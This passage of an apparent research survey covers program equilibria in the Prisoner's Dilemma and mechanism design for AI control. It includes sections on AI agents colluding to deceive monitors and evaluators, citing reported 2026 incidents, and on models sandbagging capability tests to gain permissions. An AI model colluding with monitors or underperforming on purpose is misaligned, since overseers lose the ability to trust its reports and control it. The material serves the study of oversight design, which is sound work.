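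FairBot cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, so it gets 3 when it could have had 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against unconditional cooperators. It has to assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent for this extra check, because proving that FairBot defects against a defector means proving that a search for a proof will fail. PrudentBot also rewards a program in one game for what it would do in another, which Yudkowsky and Soares would call unfair.

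Relying on proof also has a practical drawback. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that it may be hard or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. If FairBot couldn't find a proof that a network would cooperate, it would defect, even if the network was certain to cooperate. FairBot's response therefore depends on how easily a program's behaviour can be proved, as well as on the behaviour itself.

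### Cooperating by simulation

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, returned to the idea of running the other program and found a simple way to stop the infinite loop. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, the program, called the $\varepsilon$-grounded FairBot, cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program on its own code and copies the result.

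Suppose two programs each cooperate with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise simulate the opponent's play against them and copy its move. When they meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. Each run has a chance $\varepsilon$ of ending the chain, so the chain ends with probability 1, after $1/\varepsilon$ runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and every earlier one copies it, so both players always cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, which starts a repeated game by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

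Whether this is an equilibrium depends on $\varepsilon$. Suppose your partner submits an ε-grounded FairBot and you submit a program that defects against it with probability $d$. Your program receives the same input in the simulation as in the real game, so it defects with probability $d$ in both, and the two random draws are independent. Your partner defects only if it runs the simulation and sees a defection, which has probability $(1-\varepsilon)d$. Your expected payoff is

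$$3(1-d)\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)d\big) + 5d\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)d\big) + d \cdot (1-\varepsilon)d.$$

The terms cover mutual cooperation, your defecting against a cooperating partner, and mutual defection. The remaining case, in which only your partner defects, pays you 0. Multiplying out gives

$$3 + (3\varepsilon - 1)\,d - (1-\varepsilon)\,d^2.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is at most 1/3, any defection brings the partner's payoff below 3, so the partner does best by cooperating. If $\varepsilon$ is above 1/3, the middle term is positive and outweighs the last one when $d$ is small enough, so a partner who defects occasionally earns more than 3. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium only if $\varepsilon \leq 1/3$.

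The reason is easier to see for a very small increase in $d$. You gain 2 by defecting against a cooperator and lose 3 if your partner stops cooperating, but your partner responds only a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the time. Occasional defection therefore raises your expected payoff when $2 > 3(1-\varepsilon)$.

Defecting occasionally can earn more than always cooperating even when always defecting earns less, so checking only whether an agent gains by always defecting is not enough. Always defecting earns $1 + 4\varepsilon$, which is more than the 3 from always cooperating only if $\varepsilon$ is above 1/2. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$, always defecting earns 2.6, but defecting one time in six earns about 3.017.

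*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a looser limit of 2/3, because defecting against a cooperator has a payoff of 4 instead of 5 in its version of the game. Defecting then gains you 1 whatever your partner does, whereas with a payoff of 5 it gains you 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so the first few defections are the most tempting.

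A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes the program safer but slower. Each chain takes about 3 runs at $\varepsilon = 1/3$ and 100 at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Unlike FairBot, the program can lose to a defector, because it cooperates with probability $\varepsilon$ against any opponent.

Oesterheld's 2022 note also covers players who choose different methods. He proved that FairBot, the ε-grounded FairBot and a PrudentBot slightly modified to tolerate the small chance that an ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with a defector all cooperate with one another. They also cooperate with a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. CliqueBot cooperates with none of these programs. This is good evidence that the newer programs are robust in a way that CliqueBot is not, since programmers could choose different methods without consulting one another and still cooperate.

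### How many outcomes are possible?

Mutual cooperation is only one of many outcomes that code-reading can sustain. Tennenholtz proved what game theorists call a folk theorem, which describes all the payoffs that players can get in a program equilibrium. A set of payoffs is possible if and only if some combination of independently randomised strategies produces it and every player $i$ gets at least

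$$\min_{s_{-i}} \max_{a_i} u_i(s_{-i}, a_i).$$

This is player $i$'s minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the other players can hold $i$ to when $i$ responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1. The proof uses programs like CliqueBot, which play their part if everyone has submitted the expected program and punish anyone who hasn't.

Some of these equilibria are unequal. Suppose A always cooperates and B cooperates 60% of the time. A gets 1.8 on average and B gets 3.8. A can't do better by submitting a different program, because B's program would then always defect, leaving A with at most 1.

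Cooper and colleagues asked how many of these outcomes programs can reach by simulating one another, without comparing text. With three players, the ε-grounded approach may never finish running. A program that simulates each of its two opponents with probability $1-\varepsilon$ starts $2 - 2\varepsilon$ simulations on average. For small $\varepsilon$ that is nearly two, and each of those starts nearly two more.

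Simulating just one opponent, chosen at random, doesn't always help. In an example from the paper, three players get 6 each if they all cooperate, but player 2 or player 3 can get 11 by defecting. Both other players must act to stop this. One has to defect in return while player 1 transfers money away from the first defector. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection, player 1 can't tell whom to punish, because player 2 may have defected first or may be punishing player 3.

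The paper's solution is to give all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to compute which round of an imaginary repeated game it is in, then simulates every program in every earlier round, which reveals who defected first. A simulated program has no way to determine how many rounds come after it, so it has to act as though its action might be the real one. With this shared randomness, simulation can reach any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than their minimax payoff.

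Cooper and colleagues proved that, without shared randomness, simulation-based programs cannot reach every payoff covered by Tennenholtz's theorem. Their own programs still reach all of those strictly above the minimax in games where each player's action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, whatever the others do. Oesterheld's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, is such a game, but the version with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 is not. It is not known exactly which equilibria simulation can reach in general.

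### Programs written by language models

Most of this theory concerns programs of a few lines. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models could read and write such programs. The models first read the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code, so it was mostly following the logic rather than recognising familiar labels.

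In one experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each match lasted ten rounds, and after each match the agents could read their opponent's last program and rewrite their own. The programs inspected their opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents settled on simple strategies similar to tit for tat.

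Repetition alone can sustain cooperation, and the agents increasingly relied on it, so the experiment is weaker evidence for program equilibrium than it first seems. The results also varied by game. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated how a population would change if more successful types of agent became more common. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of agents instructed to cooperate was stable, but so was a population instructed to deceive. In a more complex game about collecting coins, agents that simply maximised their own payoff displaced both.

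### Seeing only a similarity score

Real agents rarely see each other's full code. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies programs that receive only a single number measuring how different they are from each other.

In the main example, each player chooses a threshold for its program, which cooperates if the difference it observes is no greater than that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, separately for each program. If both players choose a threshold of 1, both programs always cooperate.

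Suppose you lower your threshold by a small amount $x$ to defect more often. Your program becomes stricter and also measures a larger difference, so it now defects with probability $2x$. Your partner's program measures the larger difference too and defects with probability $x$. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, you gain $2x$ from your own defections and lose $3x$ from your partner's, so the change leaves you worse off.

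The result depends on the payoffs, much as it did for the ε-grounded FairBot. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, your defections gain you about $4x$ and your partner's still lose you about $3x$, so you benefit from lowering the threshold. This measure of similarity then no longer sustains full cooperation, but a different measure could. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues proved that for any outcome in which every player gets at least their minimax payoff, some measure of difference makes it an equilibrium, even if the measure has only two values, so one bit of the right information can support every outcome that full access to the code can.

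Similarity may also help players avoid lopsided outcomes. The paper proves that in certain symmetric games, any Pareto-optimal equilibrium (one where no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another) gives both players the same payoff. The result requires a measure of difference that treats the players alike, is lowest for exact copies, and reveals little when it is high. Roughly, a player getting less than the other could do better by submitting a copy of the other's program.

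Finding these equilibria by training is harder. In one experiment, pairs of neural networks took turns learning the best response to each other in a complicated version of the game, where mutual cooperation pays −1 and mutual defection pays −5. Across 26 runs that started from random weights, they generally ended in mutual defection. A network gains nothing from cooperating with similar partners unless its partner already does the same, so neither network learns to do it.

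The researchers then pretrained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents. After that, 26 of 28 runs reached partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77. The networks had cooperated almost fully after pretraining but unlearned some of it once they began training against each other. Training could stay near cooperative equilibria, but it needed help from pretraining to reach them.

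### Seeing only a belief

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, November 2026) treats partial information more generally. Each program receives a belief about its opponent, meaning a probability for every program in $\Sigma$. A transparency map $\tau$ determines which belief each opponent produces. If you submit $\pi_1$ and your partner submits $\pi_2$, your program plays $\text{run}(\pi_1 \| \tau(\pi_2))$. With full transparency, the belief gives probability 1 to the true program. With no transparency, every opponent produces the same belief, and the game reduces to the ordinary one.

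In the terms used by Duclaux and colleagues, a player has undetectable deviations if, whatever program they have submitted, they could swap it for one that takes any action they like without changing their partner's belief. If both players have undetectable deviations, the only outcomes of pure program equilibria (those without randomising between programs) are the pure Nash equilibria of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. Information about a program's style or origin therefore doesn't help players cooperate unless it is tied to how the program will act. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of testing a program on a fixed set of inputs, which doesn't constrain its behaviour in the real interaction if it can distinguish that interaction from the tests.

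The paper also puts the theory of proof-based programs on firmer ground. The researchers wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code. Among the results is the solution to an open problem, what happens when FairBot with a limit on proof length meets CupodBot. (The paper calls this FairBot "DupocBot", for "defect unless proof of cooperation".)

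The solution uses the symmetry between the two programs. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns FairBot into CupodBot, and turns any proof about one into an equally long proof about the other. The two must therefore take opposite actions when they meet. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot must defect and CupodBot must cooperate, whatever the limit on proof length.

In an earlier paper, Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and stated that it would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. Duclaux and colleagues corrected this by proving that it defects against every program once its proof limit is long enough. If the program defects, the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" is true because the program doesn't cooperate. A proof that it will defect is therefore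 enough to make it defect, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

Of the 78 pairings among twelve programs, 69 have been decided. The other nine depend on an unsolved problem about how long a proof a proof system needs to show that none of its own proofs up to a given length reaches a contradiction. For these nine, the main experiments assume that the programs don't find the proofs in question.

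The experiments use eight programs: FairBot, CupodBot, an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector and four programs that simulate their opponents. Each payoff is 1 lower than in the 4, 3, 1, 0 game. At full transparency, the programs always cooperate in some equilibria, always defect in others, and cooperate with probability 11/18 in one. FairBot appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium. In 1,000 simulated populations with random starting mixtures, programs that earned more than average became more common, and all 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation.

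They then reduced transparency, measured as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. Under partial transparency, a program cooperates if it assigns a total probability of at least $\alpha$ to opponents it would cooperate with. A higher $\alpha$ makes the program more cautious. One set of signals made programs that act alike hard to tell apart, and another did the same for programs with similar code. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

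| Caution ($\alpha$) | Signals based on behaviour | Signals based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold was abrupt. With behavioural signals and $\alpha = 0.8$, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges, where they cycled between partly cooperative mixtures.

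These thresholds depend on the assumption about the unsolved pairings. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but when programs are cautious, some separate ranges of low transparency do too. The more secure finding is that substantial transparency can sustain cooperation among these eight programs. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether equilibria that exist at one level of transparency always exist at higher levels.

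### Collusion

The theory describes cooperation between the players, which may be bad for everyone else. In the original prisoner's dilemma, for example, the prisoners cooperate by refusing to give evidence against each other.

Suppose a developer has two AI agents check each other's work and report any misconduct. Each agent does better by reporting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual silence to mutual reporting. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which silence is cooperation. If the agents know nothing about each other, both report, as the developer intended. If each can verify that the other will stay silent only in return for silence, they can use FairBot's strategy, and neither gains by breaking the agreement. The mathematics is the same as for cooperation that people would welcome.

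Duclaux and colleagues raise this concern about debate, in which AI systems challenge each other's arguments, and about schemes in which one model monitors another. They cite reports of incidents in 2026 involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator. Some agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others, seemingly against their own interests. Program games offer one possible explanation, but the paper's experiments concern eight small programs and cannot show that those agents reasoned this way.

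A developer therefore has reason to control what agents can learn about one another separately from what people can learn about them. The developer can show an agent's weights or reasoning to human overseers without showing them to the agent's monitor or to the other agents it works with. Using copies of one model as both agent and monitor may be risky even if neither can read the other, because each could know that the other is similar to itself.

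### Choosing an equilibrium, and reading a network

Letting agents read one another's code adds equilibria to a game without removing the old ones. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency, alongside cooperative outcomes and ones that favour one player. The theory doesn't determine which equilibrium independent players will reach. If each player submits a program designed for an equilibrium that favours them, the two programs could end up punishing each other.

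The simulated populations partly answer the question, but the results depend on which programs the researchers include. When Duclaux and colleagues added two programs to the original eight, the share of populations reaching full cooperation fell from 100% to 97.5%. One of the added programs singles out FairBot for defection. Robustness also lacks an agreed definition. Oesterheld told Filan that researchers have an intuitive sense of which programs are robust but haven't formalized it as a solution concept. For instance, it is unclear how severely a program should punish a partner that cooperates 95% of the time.

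A neural network's weights are code in the sense that anyone who has them can run the network, but they are far harder to reason about than a ten-line program. Filan and Oesterheld both treat the proof-based results partly as a metaphor for agents that have good reasons to trust each other, and Filan was unsure whether anything like Löb's theorem holds for beliefs that fall short of proof. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues also point out that if two networks read each other's weights, at least one has to take in a network with at least as many parameters as itself, whereas most successful models are far larger than their inputs.

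Cooper and colleagues consider simulation more practical because it doesn't require understanding the weights. But the calculation for the ε-grounded FairBot relies on a program acting the same way in a simulation as in the real game, so its guarantee fails for a network that can distinguish the two. Duclaux and colleagues suggest that interpretability research could help by finding features of a network's computation that other agents can use to predict what it will do.

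## What can a designer achieve when an agent's type can be checked?

In a program game, the players read one another and then act. A developer deciding how far to trust an AI system instead sets the rules first, and the system responds to them, perhaps knowing things about itself that the developer does not. Economists call the study of such rules mechanism design. Most of their theory assumes that the designer learns only what agents choose to report. Fewer economists have studied how much more the designer can achieve by checking some of those reports, as a developer might by reading a system's internals.

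### Getting agents to report truthfully

An agent's type is its private information, such as its preferences, abilities and knowledge. A mechanism is a rule that assigns an outcome to every combination of messages the agents might send. A mechanism in which agents report their types is incentive compatible if each agent does best by reporting truthfully.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), written to explain that year's Nobel prize in economics, gives the example of a public project such as a bridge. Each person reports how much the bridge is worth to them, and the town builds it if the total exceeds the cost. Each person then pays the cost minus the total that everyone else reported. Suppose the bridge costs 100 and three people value it at 50, 40 and 30. The town builds it, and they pay 30, 20 and 10. Nobody can get the bridge for less by understating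 its value to them, because their payment depends only on other people's reports. Understating can only stop a bridge they would have been glad to pay for. But the payments total only 60, so the town has to find the other 40 elsewhere.

A mechanism can have any number of messages and rounds, but the revelation principle lets the designer ignore most of the possibilities. It states that any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism is also an equilibrium outcome of one in which agents just report their types and have no reason to lie. To see why, suppose an agent of type $t$ sends the message $m(t)$ in an equilibrium of some mechanism. The designer can build a new mechanism in which the agent reports a type, and a report of $t'$ leads to whatever $m(t')$ led to in the old one. An agent of type $t$ could gain by reporting $t'$ only if it could have gained in the old mechanism by sending $m(t')$.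 It couldn't have, because $m(t)$ was its equilibrium message, so it has no reason to lie in the new one.

The new mechanism may have other equilibria, including bad ones, so, as with program games, showing that a good equilibrium exists doesn't show that agents will reach it. Whitmeyer (2026) proved in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* that the principle holds in every environment only if the designer assumes that agents will play the equilibrium she likes best. In the simplest example, two agents are equally happy if both tell the truth or both lie, but lying is worse for the designer. Offering a third message can eliminate the lying equilibrium, but no mechanism in which agents only report their types can do so and still give the designer her best payoff.

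### When an agent can imitate only some types

Reports are useless if every agent wants the same thing and can claim to be anyone. If all loan applicants want the lowest interest rate, they will all claim to be whichever type gets it. But someone who is unemployed and deep in debt can't usually pass as a wealthy person with a secure career, as Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer point out in *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021). Green and Laffont's *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (1986) introduced a model of this situation, which economists call partial verification, where the messages an agent can send depend on its true type.

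Partial verification can sometimes replace payments as a way to get agents to report truthfully. *Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money* (Ceppi, Kash and Frongillo, 2019) describes a government that allocates business licences and can check whether a company has enough stock to use them, so companies can understate their demand but not exaggerate it. If each company wants just one particular bundle of licences, this check alone can make companies report truthfully under any allocation rule for which payments could do so. The check is not enough if companies would accept either of two bundles. The designer needs to detect only those lies that an agent could profit from.

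The revelation principle can fail under partial verification. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, there are three types of applicant, numbered from worst to best. Type 1 can pass as type 2, and type 2 can pass as type 3, but type 1 can't pass as type 3. The designer wants to accept types 2 and 3 and reject type 1.

To rely on truthful reports, the designer has to accept anyone who reports being type 2, which lets in type 1 as well. If the designer instead accepts only those who report being type 3, type 2 can get in by falsely claiming to be type 3, a claim type 1 can't make. The desired outcome is possible only if type 2 lies. The earlier proof fails here because its new mechanism gives the report "type 2" the result that used to require the message "type 3", which type 1 could not send.

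This can't happen if imitation is transitive, meaning that whenever type 1 can imitate type 2 and type 2 can imitate type 3, type 1 can also imitate type 3. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2020) gives a short proof for a designer who accepts or rejects applicants. The designer can replace any rule with one that accepts an applicant if the old rule would have accepted at least one type the applicant can imitate. Under transitivity, any type an applicant could reach by first imitating another type is one they can already imitate directly, so lying gains them nothing. The same applicants get in as under the old rule.

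Transitivity also makes the best mechanism easier to compute. Zhang and colleagues proved that without transitivity, finding it is NP-hard, even with only two outcomes and agents who all have the same preferences, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP. They also give an efficient algorithm for finding the best mechanism that doesn't randomise when imitation is transitive and agents share the same preferences.

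The three-type example depends on treating an agent's claim and its evidence as the same message. Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, showed that the revelation principle holds again if the mechanism also specifies what evidence to present. An applicant can then truthfully say "I am type 2", and the mechanism requires the evidence that only types 2 and 3 can produce, so a type 1 applicant could make the same claim but not support it.

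Most tests are less reliable than this. *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2025) studies tests that each type passes with some probability. In its model, anyone can fail on purpose, just as a pianist can play below their ability but not above it. If only type A can pass a test, the designer can use it to reward type A but not type B, because type A would fail deliberately to get type B's reward. The designer could reward either type if the score didn't depend on effort. Reading an AI system's internals may therefore have an advantage over giving it an exam, provided the system can't influence the reading. When the paper applies its model to a seller facing buyers of different types, the seller's maximum profit rises smoothly as tests become more accurate, so even a poor test can be worth something.

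### Honest reports and obedient actions

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies this theory to AI. An agent's type $t$ consists of the actions it can take, its preferences, its beliefs about the world, and the quality of the information it will receive. The designer knows none of these for certain.

Their verification order specifies which types can imitate which. The notation $t \trianglerighteq \hat t$ means that type $t$ can pass every test that type $\hat t$ can, and $C(t)$ is the set of types that $t$ can claim to be. A model that can write a working exploit can pretend that it can't, but a model that can't write one can't produce one when tested. Because an agent can withhold evidence but not fake it, the order is transitive, so the revelation principle holds.

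Many mechanisms end when the agent reports its type, but an AI agent then goes on to act. In the model, the agent first reports a type that it can substantiate. The mechanism recommends what to do and sets a reward $r$ for each action, with a reward of minus infinity for forbidden ones. The agent then receives its private information and acts. Let $a^*$ be the recommended action and $u_t$ the agent's own utility. The mechanism is incentive compatible if

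$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_t(a^*) + r(t, a^*)\big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}\big[u_t(a') + r(\hat t, a')\big]$$

for every type $\hat t$ in $C(t)$ and every way of choosing $a'$ from the actions available to type $t$. The agent must prefer being honest and obedient to any combination of lying and disobeying.

Checking for each kind of misconduct separately is not enough, because a model may benefit only from combining them. Suppose a capable model deliberately fails a hacking test, receives the broad permissions intended for weak models, and then uses them in an attack that no weak model could carry out. It might gain nothing from failing the test if it then behaved like a weak model, and it couldn't have carried out the attack with the permissions intended for strong models.

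A "report" here can be any behaviour before deployment that affects how the developer treats the model, including its test scores. Safety researchers call deliberate underperformance on tests sandbagging. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models did worse on tests after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions or to removal of the tested skill. They also note that the theory can apply even if a model doesn't understand the situation. If developers retrain or discard models they catch misbehaving, the remaining models may be ones that misbehave only when oversight is weak.

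### Sandbagging

They model sandbagging to work out when a designer should base an AI's permissions on its test scores. The right action is a number $\theta$, such as the amount of money a task requires, and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The AI sees $\theta$ and the designer doesn't. If the AI takes action $a$, the designer's loss is $(a-\theta)^2$. The AI has a bias $b \geq 0$, so it prefers the action $\theta + b$, and its loss is $(a-\theta-b)^2$.

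The designer can set a cap, which the AI spends up to whenever it would like to spend more. The best cap equals the average of $\theta$ over the cases in which the cap binds. For a known bias $b$ of at most 0.5, this gives a cap of $1-b$. The AI overspends by $b$ whenever $\theta$ is below $1-2b$, and spends exactly $1-b$ otherwise. The expected loss is therefore

$$b^2(1-2b) + \tfrac{2}{3}b^3 = b^2 - \tfrac{4}{3}b^3.$$

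If the bias is above 0.5, the best cap is 0.5. The AI then always spends 0.5, so the designer would do just as well by fixing the amount in advance.

Now suppose AIs differ in capability. An AI of capability $c$ can take any action up to $c$, and can prove any capability up to $c$ but no higher. The designer knows how an AI's bias $b(c)$ depends on its capability, so an honest score would reveal both. With full information, the designer would choose a cap of $1-b(c)$ or $c$, whichever is lower.

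In one of the paper's examples, bias falls with capability according to $b(c) = 0.5 - 0.4c$, where capability $c$ ranges from 0.5 to 1. An AI of capability 1 has a bias of 0.1 and gets a cap of 0.9, while an AI of capability 0.9 has a bias of 0.14 and gets a cap of 0.86. The more capable AI has no reason to fail a test on purpose, because that would only tighten its cap, and the less capable one would like the looser cap but can't pass the test for it. The designer can therefore offer every AI its full-information cap and get the same payoff as if she had known their capabilities.

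In another example, bias rises with capability according to $b(c) = 0.4c - 0.1$. The designer would like to set a cap of 0.7 for an AI of capability 1 and 0.78 for an AI of capability 0.8. But the first AI would then fail the harder tests on purpose to get the second one's cap. To prevent this, a higher score must never lead to a tighter cap. Since the designer wants tighter caps for more capable AIs, the best compromise is the same cap for everyone, which the designer could have set without any tests. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, this cap is about 0.749.

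Bias might also peak at intermediate levels of capability. The best policy then applies one cap to a range of models and relaxes it for the most capable, which can prove that they are past the dangerous range.

In these results, models have a reason to sandbag when the developer responds to high scores with tighter restrictions, but not when she rewards them with more freedom. If she could read capability from a model's internals, and the model couldn't lower the reading, she could apply the full-information caps in both cases. To set the caps, she has to know how bias changes with capability, and these results don't show whether real models become more or less biased as they become more capable.

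### What is reading an agent's bias worth?

A designer can't learn about bias from tests of capability if every agent is equally capable. Bergemann and colleagues also consider this case, in which every agent can take any action and claim any bias. Suppose an agent is equally likely to have a bias of 0 or 0.5. The designer would like to give the unbiased agent a cap of 1, which never constrains it, and the biased agent a cap of 0.5. If she asks the agent for its bias, the biased agent will claim to be unbiased.

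Bergemann and colleagues proved that no menu of permitted actions does better than a single cap when biases are not too large. The best cap is

$$1 - \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[b^2]},$$

which is $1 - \sqrt{0.125} \approx 0.646$ here. The table compares the designer's expected loss under this cap with her loss under three other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Loss if bias is 0 | Loss if bias is 0.5 | Average loss |
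|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Always spend 0.5, without using the AI | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| One cap of 0.646 | 0.015 | 0.093 | 0.054 |
| Read the bias, then set a cap of 1 or 0.5 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.042 |

Reading the bias exactly lowers the average loss from about 0.054 to about 0.042, or by 23%. More of the improvement comes from the unbiased agent, which is no longer under a cap meant for the biased agent. With a cap of 0.5, the biased agent always spends 0.5, so the designer in effect no longer uses its knowledge.

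An imperfect reading can still help the designer. Suppose it always recognises the unbiased agent but mistakes the biased one for unbiased with probability $q$. If the designer keeps using caps of 1 and 0.5, her loss from a biased agent with a cap of 1 is $1/6$, and her average loss is $(1+q)/24$. This exceeds the loss from a single cap when $q$ is above about 0.29. A designer who knew $q$ could avoid this by tightening the cap for agents that appear unbiased. If she overestimates the reading's accuracy, she may do worse than without it.

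### Alignment and interpretability

A developer can also change how biased its models are likely to be. Bergemann and colleagues describe a training method by the average $\bar b$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the bias in the agents it produces. They call a low average "alignment" and a low variance "interpretability". This use of "interpretability" is unusual because it refers to how certain the designer is about an agent's bias, regardless of how she became certain.

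Alignment and interpretability are substitutes in choosing the cap, because the designer can justify a looser cap by reducing either the agent's average bias $\bar b$ or the variance $\sigma^2$ of that bias. The best cap is $1 - \sqrt{\bar b^2 + \sigma^2}$, so an agent with a known bias of 0.354 gets the same cap, 0.646, as the agent whose bias might be 0 or 0.5.

But each is worth more when the other is high, at least when biases are spread symmetrically around their average. Suppose the average bias is 0.3, and an agent is equally likely to be 0.1 above or below it. Removing this uncertainty, so that every agent has a bias of exactly 0.3, reduces the designer's loss by about 0.001. If the average bias is 0.1, removing the same uncertainty reduces the loss by about 0.007. A better-aligned agent gets a looser cap, so the designer has more to lose by being wrong about it. In this model, interpretability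 research becomes more valuable as alignment improves, even though well-aligned systems might seem to need less scrutiny.

Less variance can also make the designer worse off if the best cap is less than twice the average bias. This is because lowering $\sigma^2$ changes the agents that training produces as well as what the designer knows about them. For a given average, more variance means more nearly unbiased agents and more very biased ones. The cap limits the harm from the very biased agents and leaves the others largely free. Reading an existing agent's bias can't make the designer worse off, because the designer can always ignore the reading.

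Whether caps are available also affects which training method is best. In one example, the developer can lower the average bias only by accepting more variance. Without a cap, the developer does best with an average bias of about 0.31 and a standard deviation of about 0.11, but with the best cap, the developer does best with an average of about 0.28 and a standard deviation of about 0.20. A developer who chooses a training method before deciding how to control the model can therefore choose the wrong one.

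### When the reader is biased too

So far the designer has read the agent's bias herself, but in practice she may rely on another AI system to read it, for example from the agent's reasoning trace. Bergemann and colleagues consider an overseer that sees the agent's bias $b$ exactly but doesn't know $\theta$. The overseer has its own bias $w$, so it would like the agent to choose $\theta + w$.

The designer can let the overseer approve or reject the agent, choose which actions to permit, or set the agent's rewards. If the overseer rejects the agent, the action is fixed at 0.5. Setting rewards gives the overseer the most control, because subtracting $2ba$ from the agent's payoff cancels its bias $b$ and makes it choose $\theta$. An unbiased overseer would do this, and the designer would lose nothing. An overseer with bias $w$ subtracts $2(b-w)a$ instead, so the agent chooses $\theta + w$ and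 the designer loses $w^2$.

The next table applies their formulas to the agent whose bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5. For comparison, the designer loses 0.054 if she uses one cap and no overseer.

| Overseer's bias | Approves or rejects | Chooses permitted actions | Sets rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.042 | 0.052 | 0.010 |
| 0.3 | 0.125 | 0.132 | 0.090 |

An overseer with a bias of 0.1 is well worth using, especially if it can set rewards. An overseer with a bias of 0.3 is worse than none, whatever control it has. Letting the overseer set rewards is better than the single cap only if its bias is below about 0.23.

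Giving an overseer more control can increase the designer's loss, even when the overseer is fairly good. Suppose only one agent in twenty is biased, by 0.3, and the overseer's bias is 0.1. The designer loses 0.0045 if the overseer can only approve or reject, 0.0057 if it chooses the permitted actions, and 0.01 if it sets rewards. The loss grows because nearly all the agents were already unbiased, and a more powerful overseer pulls them towards its own preferences.

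Bergemann and colleagues then found a way to avoid this loss when the designer knows only an upper limit on the overseer's bias. The overseer must choose from a menu of reward schedules, one for each bias the agent might have. Each schedule cancels the bias it was designed for and permits actions between 0 and 1. It also permits two actions far outside that range, with rewards set so that the agent takes them only if the overseer has chosen the wrong schedule.

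For example, if the overseer's bias is at most 0.1, the extreme actions could be 1.6 and −0.6. An overseer with a bias of 0.1 is tempted to understate the agent's bias by 0.1, so that the agent overspends by exactly the amount the overseer prefers. This would reduce the overseer's loss by 0.009 over the cases where $\theta$ is below 0.9. But over the cases where $\theta$ is above 0.9, the agent would jump to 1.6, adding 0.029 to the loss. The overseer therefore chooses the correct schedule, and the agent chooses $\theta$.

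This scheme solves the problem of an overseer that reads accurately but has the wrong goals. It helps much less if the overseer makes mistakes, because it works by making errors harmful, and they harm the designer too. If the overseer mistakenly reads the agent's bias as 0.1 lower than it is, the agent still jumps to 1.6 in a tenth of cases, and the designer loses about 0.051. That is nearly as much as she lost in the earlier example with a single cap and no reading.

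Agents can also provide evidence about one another. If each type of agent has different beliefs about the others, a designer can score an agent's reported type by how well that type's beliefs predict the other agents' reports. Bergemann and colleagues proved that, with large enough rewards, this can turn any behaviour the agents are capable of into an equilibrium. But the designer has to know what each type believes, and the result shows only that honesty is one equilibrium. Agents might still agree to lie together, a danger that code-reading agents already pose.

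### The assumptions behind these results

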